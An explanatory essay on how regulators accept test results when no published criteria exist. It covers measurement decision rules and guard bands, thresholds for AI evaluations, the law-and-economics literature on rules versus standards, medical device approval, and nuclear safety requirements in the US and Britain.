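# Accepting test results without published criteria: expert judgement and codified standards in regulatory review

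## Acceptance criteria and what takes their place

In regulatory review, a public authority, or a certifier working under public rules, examines test results and other evidence to decide whether people may sell or use a product. An acceptance criterion is a stated condition that a result must meet before the reviewer accepts it. Many products have criteria set out in a document beforehand. For example, a jar sold as 250 grams of marmalade has to hold 250 grams. Criteria that an authority has written down and published before the review begins form a codified standard.

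Other products have no published numerical limit. This is the case in parts of nuclear power, medical devices, aviation and building control, and for most tests of AI models. Reviewers may instead compare the product with one already in use, or assess a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Often they rely on expert judgement, a verdict drawn from training and experience. Without a published limit, reviewers have discretion, the authority to choose between verdicts that the written rules leave open. They have some discretion even where a limit exists, as a single laboratory test shows.

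### From requirement to verdict

A factory that wants to discharge waste water into a river has to meet a requirement, for instance that the discharge must not harm the river. This requirement is open-ended because it sets a goal with no measurable limit. A laboratory tests a sample for dissolved mercury, and the result is a reading with an estimate of its uncertainty. The acceptance criterion expresses the requirement as a number. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), uses a limit of 10 nanograms of mercury per litre as its example. A decision rule then determines whether the reading, given its uncertainty, leads to acceptance or rejection.

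Laboratories need a decision rule because the limit applies to the true concentration of mercury in the sample, which nobody can observe. A laboratory has only a reading, so it can always pass a product that should fail (false acceptance) or fail one that should pass (false rejection).

Suppose the limit is 10.0, the reading is 9.8 and the standard uncertainty (the standard deviation of the values that the true concentration could plausibly take) is 0.2. The reading then sits one standard uncertainty below the limit:

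z = (10.0 − 9.8) / 0.2 = 1

If the plausible values follow a normal distribution, the chance that the sample conforms is Φ(1), or about 84%, so accepting it carries about a 16% chance of false acceptance. The published limit of 10.0 does not determine whether that risk is acceptable.

A regulator who tolerates at most a 5% chance of false acceptance must require a margin below the limit, which metrologists call a guard band. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, sets the margin for 5% at 1.645 times the standard uncertainty. Here that is 0.33, so the laboratory accepts only readings below about 9.67. The sample at 9.8 now fails, although there is an 84% chance that its true value is within the limit.

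Other rules are in use. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, lists several, among them a lenient one that rejects an item only when the reading is clearly over the limit. Applied to the mercury sample, the choices look like this:

| Decision rule | Highest reading accepted | Verdict on 9.8 | Worst-case chance that an acceptance is false | Worst-case chance that a rejection is false |
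|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance (no guard band) | 10.0 | Accept | 50% | 50% |
| Guard band of 1.645 standard uncertainties | 9.67 | Reject | 5% | 95% |
| Guard band of 2 standard uncertainties | 9.6 | Reject | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Reject only above the limit plus 2 standard uncertainties | 10.4 | Accept | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The worst cases are readings right at the acceptance limit. A more precise instrument would reduce both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections, but would cost more. With the same instrument, moving the limit reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

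Where to set the acceptance limit depends on which mistake is considered worse, and therefore on who should bear the doubt. OIML calls the choice of limits "business or policy decisions" and leaves them outside its guide, and its own examples favour different sides. In the waste water example, the guard band protects the river. In the speeding example, the margin protects the driver. With a radar uncertainty of 2% and a requirement of 99.9% confidence that the driver exceeded 100 km/h, a ticket can be issued only from about 107 km/h. Anti-doping laboratories, as ILAC describes, use the same multiplier of 1.645 as the water example above, but they add the margin to the threshold to give the athlete the benefit of the doubt.

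The percentages in the table give the risk for a single sample about which the laboratory knows nothing else. A customer with a long record of reliable instruments can instead ask for a rule that limits the average risk across all of them. ILAC warns that a rule with a 2% average risk may still accept an individual instrument that has a close to 50% chance of being out of tolerance.

Certifiers who all cite ILAC's guidelines still settle these questions differently. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, describes a rule that compares the reading with the limit "without considering the measurement uncertainty". UKAS considers a verdict reached that way worthless. In its example, a product with a tolerance of plus or minus 1 and a reading of 0.5 passes whether the uncertainty is 0.1, which makes conformity practically certain, or 10, which makes it 8% likely. The testing company Kiwa sorts results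 into four classes and accepts "possible agreement" with an asterisk, although the chance of false acceptance in that class can approach 50%. IECEx, the international certification scheme for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, has acknowledged that it had not agreed an approach and that its certifiers and laboratories would probably interpret the matter differently. The 9.8 sample would pass under TÜV Rheinland's rule, pass with an asterisk under Kiwa's, and fail at a laboratory that had agreed on the 5% guard band. According to UKAS, many published standards contain no decision rule.

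### AI evaluations and their scores

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, grade its answers, and report a score, often using a second model to help with the grading. Most automated evaluations are capability evaluations, which measure how well the model performs certain tasks.

A score alone does not determine whether a model passes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends using human or other baselines to judge whether a result such as 10% is strong or poor. A baseline does not establish how much better than a person the model has to be. A high score in diagnosing disease counts in favour of release, but a high score in breaking into computer networks may count against it. Some developers therefore set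 capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them.

A high accuracy figure can also be uninformative. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is rare, and if two people in a thousand have it, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is 99.8% accurate but misses every case. Plain accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally serious errors, although few patients would consider them equal.

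The tools of metrology apply to AI once someone sets a limit. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) compares a score and its 95% interval with two illustrative thresholds. Its decision rule allows the action at a threshold of 0.75, because the whole interval lies above it, but at 0.80, which falls inside the interval, the rule escalates the decision instead of allowing or denying the action.

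*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) goes further and states acceptance criteria for a system whose uses include identifying rescue zones underground. One criterion caps how often the model may name a class that is no longer present when the evaluators measure again. Guessing would produce that error at a rate of 0.558, and the cap is half of this, 0.279. So evaluators can write acceptance criteria for AI, at least for a narrow system with a known job. But the calculation gives no reason to set the cap at half the guessing rate rather than a third or a quarter.

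### Where the criterion is missing

People who say that a field "has no standard" may mean any of three gaps, and each needs a different remedy.

The field may lack an agreed test method. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the American standards institute NIST that was open for comment until March 2026, says that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Two competent laboratories can test the same model and report different scores. A prompt that suits the model badly will understate what it can do, and an evaluator who works harder to draw out its abilities will find more of them. The field needs work on measurement, since a pass mark is of little use when nobody can say which score it applies to.

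Sometimes a test method exists but no limit has been set for its results. This is common in calibration, where laboratories routinely report a value and its uncertainty without a pass or fail verdict and, as UKAS explains, leave the customer to decide whether the result is acceptable. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are nine countries and the European Union, likewise takes evaluators from objectives through test design to debugging but places the interpretation of results outside its scope. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST offers a statistical model for stating the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely, with data from 22 leading language models, but the scores must still be compared with a criterion to decide whether they are acceptable.

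The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling that defines that level. They expect the European standard now in preparation to prescribe procedure and leave the threshold largely to the companies. Setting such a threshold requires a decision about how many errors, and which errors, people should have to accept, and more measurement will not settle that.

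The last possibility is that reviewers apply an existing limit written for another kind of product. This gap is the hardest to notice because the review has a test, a number and a pass mark, so it looks complete. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an example from AI evaluation. When one language model grades another's answers, evaluators measure how well its grades agree with those of other graders using kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. They then interpret the result on the Landis–Koch scale, which labels values above 0.61 "substantial" but comes from behavioural science and concerns human raters. The paper calls using this scale as a pass mark for AI graders "a category error" and proposes thresholds that rise with the stakes, starting from 0.67 on a related statistic for exploratory work. Whether or not those numbers are right, the objection is sound.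 A borrowed limit needs an argument that it fits the new product, and a familiar label like "substantial" tends to hide that this argument is missing.

Closing all three gaps would still leave some matters to judgement. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) records a pass, a fail or a "cannot determine" against each criterion and calculates how many of the criteria the evaluators have tested. It relies on human experts to judge whether the criteria capture the right things and whether the evidence is sufficient.

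### What "no published criteria" can mean

When a reviewer rejects a company's test results and there is no published criterion behind the decision, the company cannot tell from the letter how the reviewer reached it. There are three quite different possible explanations.

The authority may have a written criterion that it does not publish. Kiwa, for example, publishes a one-page summary of its decision rule and refers to a numbered procedure for the details. Applicants cannot design a product to meet a criterion they cannot read, and outsiders cannot criticise it. But every reviewer can work from the same version, and an auditor or a court can ask to see it.

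The reviewers may instead have a criterion that they have never put into words, but recognise an unacceptable result when they see one. UKAS says that customers who ask a laboratory to ignore uncertainty usually do have "some unarticulated belief" about how much would be too much, and that a conversation before the test can turn it into a number. In one of its examples, a customer wants to know whether a thread survives a load of 10 newtons. The laboratory explains that it can measure the load to within 0.1 newtons and proposes to apply 10.1 newtons, which is roughly what the customer had already assumed it would do.

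When a boundary is hard to put into words, the person who applies it can still be tested. UKAS describes an inspector who grades the fading of a textile as none, mild, moderate, strong or total. Nobody can calculate an uncertainty for "moderate", but a laboratory can give the inspector reference samples with known grades and count the mistakes. In the example, the inspector misclassifies fewer than 0.5% of the samples. Known cases like these can be used to check a tacit criterion for consistency (whether different reviewers reach the same verdict) and accuracy (whether the verdicts are right), provided that somebody knows the right answers.

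The most troubling possibility is that the reviewer formed the criterion only after seeing the result. In that case, there was no criterion to disclose or check at the time of the test. ILAC notes that the same measurement can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one, so it expects the laboratory and its customer to agree the decision rule before anyone measures. Once the reviewer knows that the mercury reading is 9.8, the choice between simple acceptance and a 5% guard band decides whether it passes. A reviewer who could pick any rule from the table afterwards might accept a reading of 10.3, which has about a 7% chance of conforming, and reject one of 9.65, which has a 96% chance, and could cite a recognised rule both times. The error rates in the table would then not apply, because they assume that the rule does not depend on the reading.

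After months on an application, a reviewer who sees a borderline result may sincerely come to think that such a result was always acceptable. ILAC gives no figures on how often this happens. The objection to it is logical, because if reviewers can move the pass mark to fit the result, the result is no evidence that the product is good enough.

Some adjustment after the first results is still legitimate. Evaluators who grade an AI model's open-ended answers often cannot foresee every kind of answer, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that they may have to refine the scoring guide after seeing early outputs. It asks them to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. With that record, an outsider can at least see whether the evaluators fixed a flaw in the scoring guide or changed the standard for passing.

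## When it pays to write criteria in advance

If regulators wrote every acceptance criterion before anyone tested a product, reviewers could not change the pass mark to fit the result. Regulators leave criteria unwritten partly because drafting a good one takes research and consultation, and that effort is wasted if few products are reviewed under it. Legal economists have a theory of when the effort is worthwhile. They developed it for laws in general, but it applies to product review with little change.

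### Before or after the conduct

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, argued that the best degree of precision for a law is the one that makes the total cost lowest, and that it varies from law to law. A more precise law costs more to draft and goes out of date sooner, but people can better predict how a court will apply it and spend less on disputes.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule's content is decided before people act, while a standard's is decided afterwards, when a court or an official applies it to what somebody did. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule. Under a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, which is a standard, a driver who did 95 in fog learns in court whether that was reasonable. Kaplow's "standard" is an open-ended requirement, whereas engineers use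 the word for a published document full of numbers, which he would call a rule.

A rule costs more to create than an open-ended requirement, because somebody has to decide in advance how to treat situations that may never arise. But an open-ended requirement costs more to use. According to Kaplow, people have to work out what it means before they act, and the adjudicator has to work it out again afterwards.

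In product review, the conduct that criteria can guide is mostly design, which happens long before the verdict. If reviewers fix a pass mark after the design is finished but before the test, they are too late to guide the manufacturer but can still keep the result from influencing the mark. Reviewers therefore need to write criteria much earlier to guide designers than to keep themselves honest.

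### A break-even example

Suppose a rule costs 400 to write and 5 to apply to each case, while an open-ended requirement costs 20 to write and 45 per case. (The unit does not matter; it could be thousands of pounds or days of staff time.) After n cases the totals are:

rule: 400 + 5n

open-ended requirement: 20 + 45n

The rule costs 380 more at the start but saves 40 per case, so it is cheaper overall from the tenth case on (380 / 40 = 9.5).

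That assumes the rule stays usable. If the technology changes so fast that the agency must write a new rule after every eight cases, each round of eight comes to 400 + 40 = 440 under the rule and 8 × 45 = 360 under the open-ended requirement. The rule's total is then 80 higher in every round, so it never breaks even.

| Cases reviewed | Open-ended requirement | Rule that lasts | Rule rewritten every eight cases |
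|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 405 | 405 |
| 8 | 380 | 440 | 440 |
| 9 | 425 | 445 | 845 |
| 10 | 470 | 450 | 850 |
| 40 | 1,820 | 600 | 2,200 |

Fon and Parisi's *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* models how specific a law should be, using the same two quantities: the volume of litigation and the speed at which law becomes obsolete. Volume can matter more than the rate of change, so a rule may be justified for a product that changes every year but comes in thousands of versions, and may not be for one that changes every decade but has two manufacturers.

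The cost of rewriting matters too. If a revision costs only 200 because the agency can keep most of the old text, then after sixteen cases the rule has cost 680 and the open-ended requirement 740. So fast-moving technology makes written criteria the more expensive choice only when the agency has to rewrite them from scratch.

The example so far includes only the agency's costs. Suppose that for every company that applies, four have considered it, and that each of the four spends 10 on finding out what an open-ended requirement means but only 2 on reading a rule. The cost per case rises to 85 for the open-ended requirement and 13 for the rule, so the rule is now cheaper from the sixth case onward. It is also cheaper for the fast-moving technology, where a round of eight cases costs 504 with the rule and 680 without it. An agency that considers only its own budget will therefore write too few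 rules.

On the same figures, if an authority writes a criterion but keeps it secret, its review costs are only 5 per case, but companies still spend 40 per case guessing what the criterion is. Publishing it would save 32 per case, and the authority has already paid to draft it.

Companies may also stop trying to find out what the law requires if doing so is expensive. Kaplow argues that people's conduct is more likely to reflect a rule than an open-ended requirement when they can learn more cheaply how the rule applies. A manufacturer unsure whether reviewers will want 200 or 400 hours of endurance testing may run 400 to be safe, which wastes money if 200 would have been enough. Another may run 200 and hope the reviewers accept it. Whichever figure the reviewers have in mind, one of the two companies has done the wrong amount of testing, even if the reviewers judge both cases perfectly.

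An open-ended requirement can also become something like a rule as verdicts accumulate. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) treats precedent as part of how legal commands evolve. In the original example, suppose reviewers publish their reasons and follow them, so that each case costs 10% less than the one before until the cost reaches 5. After 21 cases, the open-ended requirement has cost about 421 and the rule 505. Each further case costs the same under both, so the rule never becomes cheaper overall. If the cost falls by only 5% per case, the rule is cheaper overall from the fourteenth case. An agency that decides case by case therefore has a strong reason to publish its reasoning, although the earliest applicants still bear most of the cost of working out what later applicants must do.

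### Adding the cost of wrong verdicts

A procedure that is easy to apply can still produce serious mistakes. Rules are usually criticised as over-inclusive (they catch harmless cases) and under-inclusive (they miss harmful ones). For example, a 100 km/h limit prohibits a careful driver from doing 105 on an empty motorway at dawn but allows another to do 95 in fog. In product review, these errors are called false rejections and false acceptances.

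Kaplow thinks this complaint treats two separate choices as one: when to give a law its content and how detailed to make it. The fog problem arises because the limit is simple. Lawmakers could write a lower limit for fog into the rule in advance, and a court applying the duty to drive reasonably could just as crudely look only at the speedometer. Comparing a one-line rule with a subtle judge therefore exaggerates what discretion contributes. The judge should be compared with a similarly detailed rule, which will be more accurate than the one-line version but will also take more work to write and read.

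The argument is limited because drafters can write exceptions only for situations they foresee. A reviewer who decides afterwards can examine the actual product and respond to a feature that nobody imagined. This advantage is much greater for new kinds of product than for familiar ones such as electric kettles.

Case-by-case verdicts bring errors of their own, because two reviewers may reach opposite conclusions on the same file and the applicant cannot know in advance who will read it. A rule's mistakes are predictable, which helps honest applicants plan but also helps dishonest ones design just to pass the test. Research on nursing homes has found inspectors applying broad standards more consistently than detailed rules, so vaguer wording does not always make verdicts less consistent.

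How much do errors change the sums? Leave the applicants' costs aside again, and suppose that a wrong verdict costs 1,000 on average and that the rule gives the wrong verdict in 15 cases out of 100. That adds 150 to each case, for a total of 155. The result now depends on the reviewers:

| Wrong verdicts by reviewers without a rule | Cost per case without a rule | When the rule becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
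| 10 in 100 | 145 | Never |
| 13 in 100 | 175 | From the 20th case |
| 20 in 100 | 245 | From the 5th case |

Raising the reviewers' error rate from 10 to 13 percent changes the answer from "never write the rule" to "write it if you expect twenty cases". An agency that knows exactly what drafting and reviewing cost may therefore still be unable to choose, because it does not know how often its reviewers are wrong. Using the same figure of 1,000 for every error is also a simplification, since false acceptances and false rejections rarely do equal harm. A rule that produces more errors in total may still be better if most of them are of the less harmful kind.

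An agency can also leave an obsolete rule in force to save the cost of rewriting it. Applying the old text still costs only 5 per case, so the accounts look normal even as the share of wrong verdicts rises. In practice this may be more dangerous than the endless rewriting in the example.

### The first device of its kind

The first medical device of its kind reaches reviewers before they have settled what to ask for. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared such devices with later ones of the same kind, using high-risk devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1977 and 2007. The first devices spent 34% longer in the approval process, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies roughly 28 months for a first device and 21 for a later one. Stern roughly estimates that a delay that long costs a company more than 7% of the total expense of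 bringing a new device of this type to market.

Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, an advantage for companies that came early. In *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, FDAnews quotes Stern as saying that drugs are a fairly uniform category with decades of regulation behind them, while devices vary far more and have a shorter history of oversight. Reviewers can probably apply what they learn from one drug application to the next more easily than they can apply what they learn from a heart valve to an insulin pump.

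Stern found that the novelty of the technology explained little of the delay in approving pioneering devices, but that approval times fell when the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. This fits Kaplow's account well. It suggests that much of the extra time went into working out what evidence an applicant should supply, and that once somebody had done that work, later applicants did not have to repeat it.

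Some of the time saved under FDA guidelines may come from the agency's experience rather than from publishing the guidelines. The agency is more likely to write a guideline for a type of device it already understands, and that understanding would shorten reviews even if the guideline were never published.

Even so, the finding points to a problem with leaving the first applicant to discover the criteria, because that company pays for an answer its competitors then use. A company that expects to sell nearly as many devices by arriving second has a reason to wait, and if every company waits, patients get the device later or not at all. An early guideline moves the cost of working out the criteria to the agency. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, from Smith School of Business, reports that Stern recommends timely guidance documents and better communication. But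 an agency that has never seen a device of a certain kind may not know enough to write a useful guideline, and a premature one could lead every applicant to collect the wrong evidence.

Shorter approval times also don't show that a guideline has improved review. The guideline may save time because reviewers stop asking for useless data, or because they stop asking a question that would have exposed a defect. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how the devices performed in patients.

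*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) examines the value of testing that delays new devices by comparing European regulation with American regulation, which requires more evidence before a device goes on sale. More testing raises the cost of entry and keeps devices off the market for longer, but buyers also learn from it which devices work. The paper reports patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American requirements. In its estimated model, US policy was indistinguishable from the policy that maximises the total benefit to buyers and sellers, while the European Union would have gained from more testing. These results don't settle whether the requirements should be in writing, but they do show that shortening the time to market isn't always a gain.

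### Regulation by principles

Some regulators have chosen to set principles or outcomes for a whole industry and let companies decide how to meet them. Decker (2018) reviewed the arguments about this approach and the experience with it in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a report for the British government.

The case for principles is largely that they are adaptable. Companies can try cheaper or safer methods without waiting for a change in the law, and they have to think about the purpose of a requirement instead of just following a checklist. Some of the regulators Decker surveyed had seen firms develop new ways of complying, which helped ideas of best practice keep up with technology. Principles also suit fields like workplace safety, where the hazards are too many and too varied to list, and goals that are hard to measure, such as the requirement that American nursing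 homes provide "a homelike environment".

However, Decker reports that smaller firms in some fields did too much or too little because they could not tell what the principles required, and that an industry of compliance consultants emerged to advise them. The consultants' fees are the interpretation costs in Kaplow's theory, and they do not appear in any regulator's budget. Some companies took the move to principles as a sign that enforcement would be lax. Critics also complained about accountability, and some suspect that politicians like principles because companies then take the blame for failures. If the regulator writes a precise rule, the public can at least see whether it is a bad one.

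Both sides use nuclear power as an example. Some commentators quoted by Decker argue that prescriptive rules will always be necessary as a backstop where an accident could be catastrophic. The presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, concluded that the regulatory system had produced "rule-following automatons" and that staff training gave too little attention to the principles of reactor safety. The two positions are compatible, because operators bound by a rule on maximum reactor temperature still need to understand alarms that the rule's writers never considered.

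Decker, who finished his review in 2015, found little systematic research comparing the two approaches, so most of these points come from case studies and regulators' accounts of their own work. These sources show that each problem occurs, but not how often, or which approach does better on average.

Regulators rarely use either approach in its pure form. They attach exceptions to their rules, or they accompany a broad goal with non-binding guidelines and "safe harbours", methods they promise to accept. A company that uses a safe-harbour method knows it will pass, and one with an unusual product can still argue its case.

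Suppose that four-fifths of the cases in the original example are routine, and that the agency can write a safe harbour for those alone at a cost of 150, on top of the 20 for the open-ended requirement. Each routine case then costs 5 and each unusual one 45, or 13 on average. This mixture is the cheapest of the three options from the 5th case to the 28th; after that, the full rule is cheapest. If the agency has to rewrite the safe harbour every eight cases, each round costs 254, compared with 360 for pure case-by-case review. The agency saves mostly because its drafters do not have to foresee the unusual cases. The saving disappears if reviewers begin to treat the listed method as the only acceptable one, because the safe harbour then becomes a full rule that nobody designed for unusual products.

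## Legal requirements that set no number

Neither American nor British law contains a figure for how safe a nuclear reactor must be. In the United States, a plant must give the public "adequate protection". In Britain, a plant's operator must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators in the two countries apply these open-ended requirements differently. The American regulator has written a large body of detailed rules, while British inspectors mostly judge the operator's own safety argument.

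### Adequate protection in the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors under the Atomic Energy Act. Section 182(a) of the Act requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", but the Act does not define the phrase. Jamali (2015), a former adviser in the Department of Energy, writes that the NRC and the courts have also deliberately avoided defining it concretely so that the NRC could decide case by case.

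The NRC needs "reasonable assurance", but not certainty, that protection is adequate. Adequate protection is how safe the plant must be, and reasonable assurance is how sure the NRC must be that the plant is that safe, but neither phrase comes with a number. In the waste water example, they would replace the mercury limit and the decision rule, respectively.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, interpreted the Act's requirements in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The dispute was about "backfitting", which means ordering changes to plants that already have a licence. Under a 1985 rule, the NRC would order such a change only if it substantially increased safety and the gain justified the cost. The rule made an exception for changes needed to prevent "undue risk", the NRC's other term for inadequate protection. But the NRC told the court that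 it would still weigh costs whenever it considered making the standard for adequate protection stricter. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued that the Act never allowed the NRC to consider costs in backfitting.

The court struck down the rule but did not accept all of the group's argument. It distinguished safety measures needed for adequate protection from those that go further. The NRC must impose the needed measures whatever they cost, and it may not consider cost when deciding which measures are needed. Section 161 of the Act also lets the NRC order measures that go further, and for those it may weigh costs against benefits as strictly as it likes.

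The judges called adequate protection "not a self-defining concept", so the NRC has to decide which measures provide it, and they added that it almost certainly will not mean zero risk. On cost, they relied mainly on the wording of section 182(a), which mentions only health and safety. Congress had called for cost-benefit analysis in other laws, including one on flood control in 1936, and could have done so here. The judges also adopted the reasoning of a 1973 licensing decision that people's need for a plant's electricity does not make the plant safer. One of the three judges, Williams, declined to join this part because the two sides did not disagree about section 182(a). In 1988 the NRC issued a clearer rule that excludes cost from decisions about adequate protection, and the rule survived a second court challenge.

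The ruling restricts the reasons the NRC may use but doesn't set a level of safety, so much depends on how the NRC classifies a measure. If it considers a new pump necessary for adequate protection, the operator has to install it whatever it costs, but if it considers the pump an extra, the operator can object that it costs too much. A commission that privately found the pump too expensive could conclude that protection was adequate without it, and an outsider would have trouble proving that cost had influenced the decision.

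### Rules, findings and safety goals

An applicant with a conventional reactor rarely has to argue about what "adequate" means, because the NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations is adequately protected. The regulations contain general design criteria, including the single-failure criterion, which requires safety functions to survive the failure of any one component. For familiar designs, these codified standards supply most of the definition of "adequate" that the Act leaves out.

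Despite this presumption, the NRC may find that a particular plant needs more than the regulations require. Jamali quotes William Ostendorff, then a commissioner, as saying that many if not all of the issues before the commission depend on how much risk it is willing to accept. In making such findings, the NRC considers calculated risks, its own precedents, the regulatory burden, the views of those affected and what Jamali calls "application of common sense".

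The NRC does have numerical safety goals, set in a 1986 policy. Under them, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks of fatal accidents and fatal cancers that its neighbours face. Because that is hard to calculate for each plant, the staff use two substitutes: damage to the reactor core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactivity no more than once in 100,000 years. At the first rate, a hundred reactors would average one damaged core per century.

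The NRC treats the health objectives behind these figures as goals, not limits. Jamali attributes this to uncertainty. The figures come from probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the ways a plant could fail and estimate the likelihood of each, and they can't be sure the list is complete. A few existing plants may also lack a large margin, so if the limit were binding, a disputed estimate could become grounds for closing one.

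NRC guidance on changes to existing plants presents the core damage and release figures as an example of a "prudent margin above adequate protection", so a plant that misses them is not necessarily unsafe in the legal sense. Jamali reads the guidance as an implicit and partly numerical definition of adequate protection, in which meeting the health goals gives reasonable assurance once a plant has sufficient safety margins and several layers of defence. He proposed that the Department of Energy adopt such a definition for its own facilities. His reading is sensible, but the NRC has never adopted it in a regulation and keeps the right to decide on other grounds.

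### A British safety case

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain. Operators have a legal duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, which ONR usually expresses as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". They demonstrate compliance in a safety case, which inspectors assess with the help of ONR's 225-page *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020).

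A company proposing a new reactor first chooses the engineering standards and limits its design will meet, and it has to explain why they are good enough. It can't simply copy them from ONR's principles, which ONR describes as insufficient on their own as a design standard. The company may take an approach that differs substantially from the principles, but ONR then expects it to show that the outcome is equivalent and may examine the case in greater depth.

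The company must next show that it follows relevant good practice, meaning the established standards and methods for that kind of equipment. This is often enough to satisfy the law, because the people who wrote the standards often considered what was reasonably practicable at the time. Where good practice is unclear or doesn't quite fit, the company must keep adding safety measures until it can show that the cost of any more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction in risk.

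An inspector then selects the principles that apply to this reactor. Most of them contain the word "should", and ONR tells inspectors to prioritise the overall balance of safety over satisfying each principle. A more hazardous facility needs more thorough analysis, and where the size of the hazard is uncertain, inspectors should err on the side of safety. After ONR gives permission, the operator must still review the whole safety case, usually every ten years.

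Each of ONR's numerical targets has two levels. A risk above the upper level is normally unacceptable, and ONR will generally not press for further reductions if the risk is below the lower level. The levels are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year for the risk that an accident at the site kills a particular person living nearby. Separate, legally binding limits apply to radiation doses.

Meeting a target does not by itself satisfy the law, because the duty to reduce risk applies at every level of risk, even below the lower target. If a company calculates a risk of 1 in 2 million but could halve it with a cheap valve, the law still requires the valve. ONR also puts good practice ahead of calculated risk. In its experience, plants that follow good practice generally have tolerable risk figures as well. A company must therefore explain why its plant lacks a safeguard that similar plants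 have, even if its risk figure is excellent.

This approach gives inspectors a lot of discretion, which a government review recently argued they had used too cautiously. According to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), the review found that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity and that the process had become more burdensome than the risks warranted. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. It also called for the safety case to become a document for the operator's own use again, rather than "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

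The taskforce also proposed replacing the gross disproportion test. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, the new test would require what is proportionate, given the level of risk and other factors. In *Quantum v Baker*, a court had already criticised the old test as "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable.

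The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations and plans to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports an assessment by the Centre for British Progress that only 10 had progressed significantly and that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. In a published policy, ONR stresses that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept, not law. It has also consulted on revising its principles, and the final version is due in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

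### Two reviewers and one more safety system

An invented case can show how much these requirements decide. A licensed reactor has two emergency cooling systems of the same design and complies with every specific rule. Analysts estimate that its core will be damaged 4 times in 100,000 years of operation. A third cooling system, of a different design, would halve that figure and cost 30 million. One reviewer wants the operator to install it, but her equally competent colleague thinks the plant is safe enough without it.

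| | Arguments for the third system | Arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The NRC can require more than its rules do; one fault could disable two identical systems; the risk estimate is uncertain | Compliance creates a presumption of adequate protection; the law does not demand zero risk; the estimate is better than the goal of 10 in 100,000 |
| Britain | The duty to reduce risk applies at every level; similar plants may have such a system, which would make it good practice; the cost may not be grossly disproportionate | Inspectors should look at the overall balance of safety; good practice is not law; the cost may be grossly disproportionate |

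Every argument in the table is legitimate, so the reviewers have to work through the numbers. Over 60 years, the third system would prevent 0.0012 accidents on average (2 in 100,000 × 60). If an accident costs 10 billion, that reduction is worth 12 million. The system therefore costs 2.5 times as much as the harm it would prevent.

For the American reviewers, this calculation matters only if protection is already adequate. If the reviewer who wants the system can persuade the NRC that two identical systems are inadequate, the operator has to pay for it whatever it costs. If she can't, the system counts as an extra, and her colleague can point out that 30 million is too much to pay for a benefit of 12 million. The two reviewers can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether protection is already adequate.

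In Britain, cost always counts, but the legal duty sets no ratio of cost to benefit at which cost becomes grossly disproportionate. One inspector may say that a ratio of 2.5 is not grossly disproportionate, given how bad a nuclear accident would be, while another may say that it plainly is. The taskforce's test would strengthen the second inspector's case against the system, although "proportionate" has no fixed ratio either.

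The reviewers may also disagree about the estimate. Suppose the reviewer who wants the third system believes that faults affecting both existing systems are more common than the analysts assumed, and that the true risk is three times as high. If the third system still halves the risk, the benefit rises to 36 million, which is more than the cost. The core damage figure rises to 12 in 100,000 years, which misses the NRC's goal. The reviewers could use data on past failures to settle this disagreement, at least in part. But if they accept the same estimate and differ only on whether 2.5 is too much, more data won't help, and someone with the authority has to decide. Advisory committees and formal dissent procedures can make sure this person hears both views.

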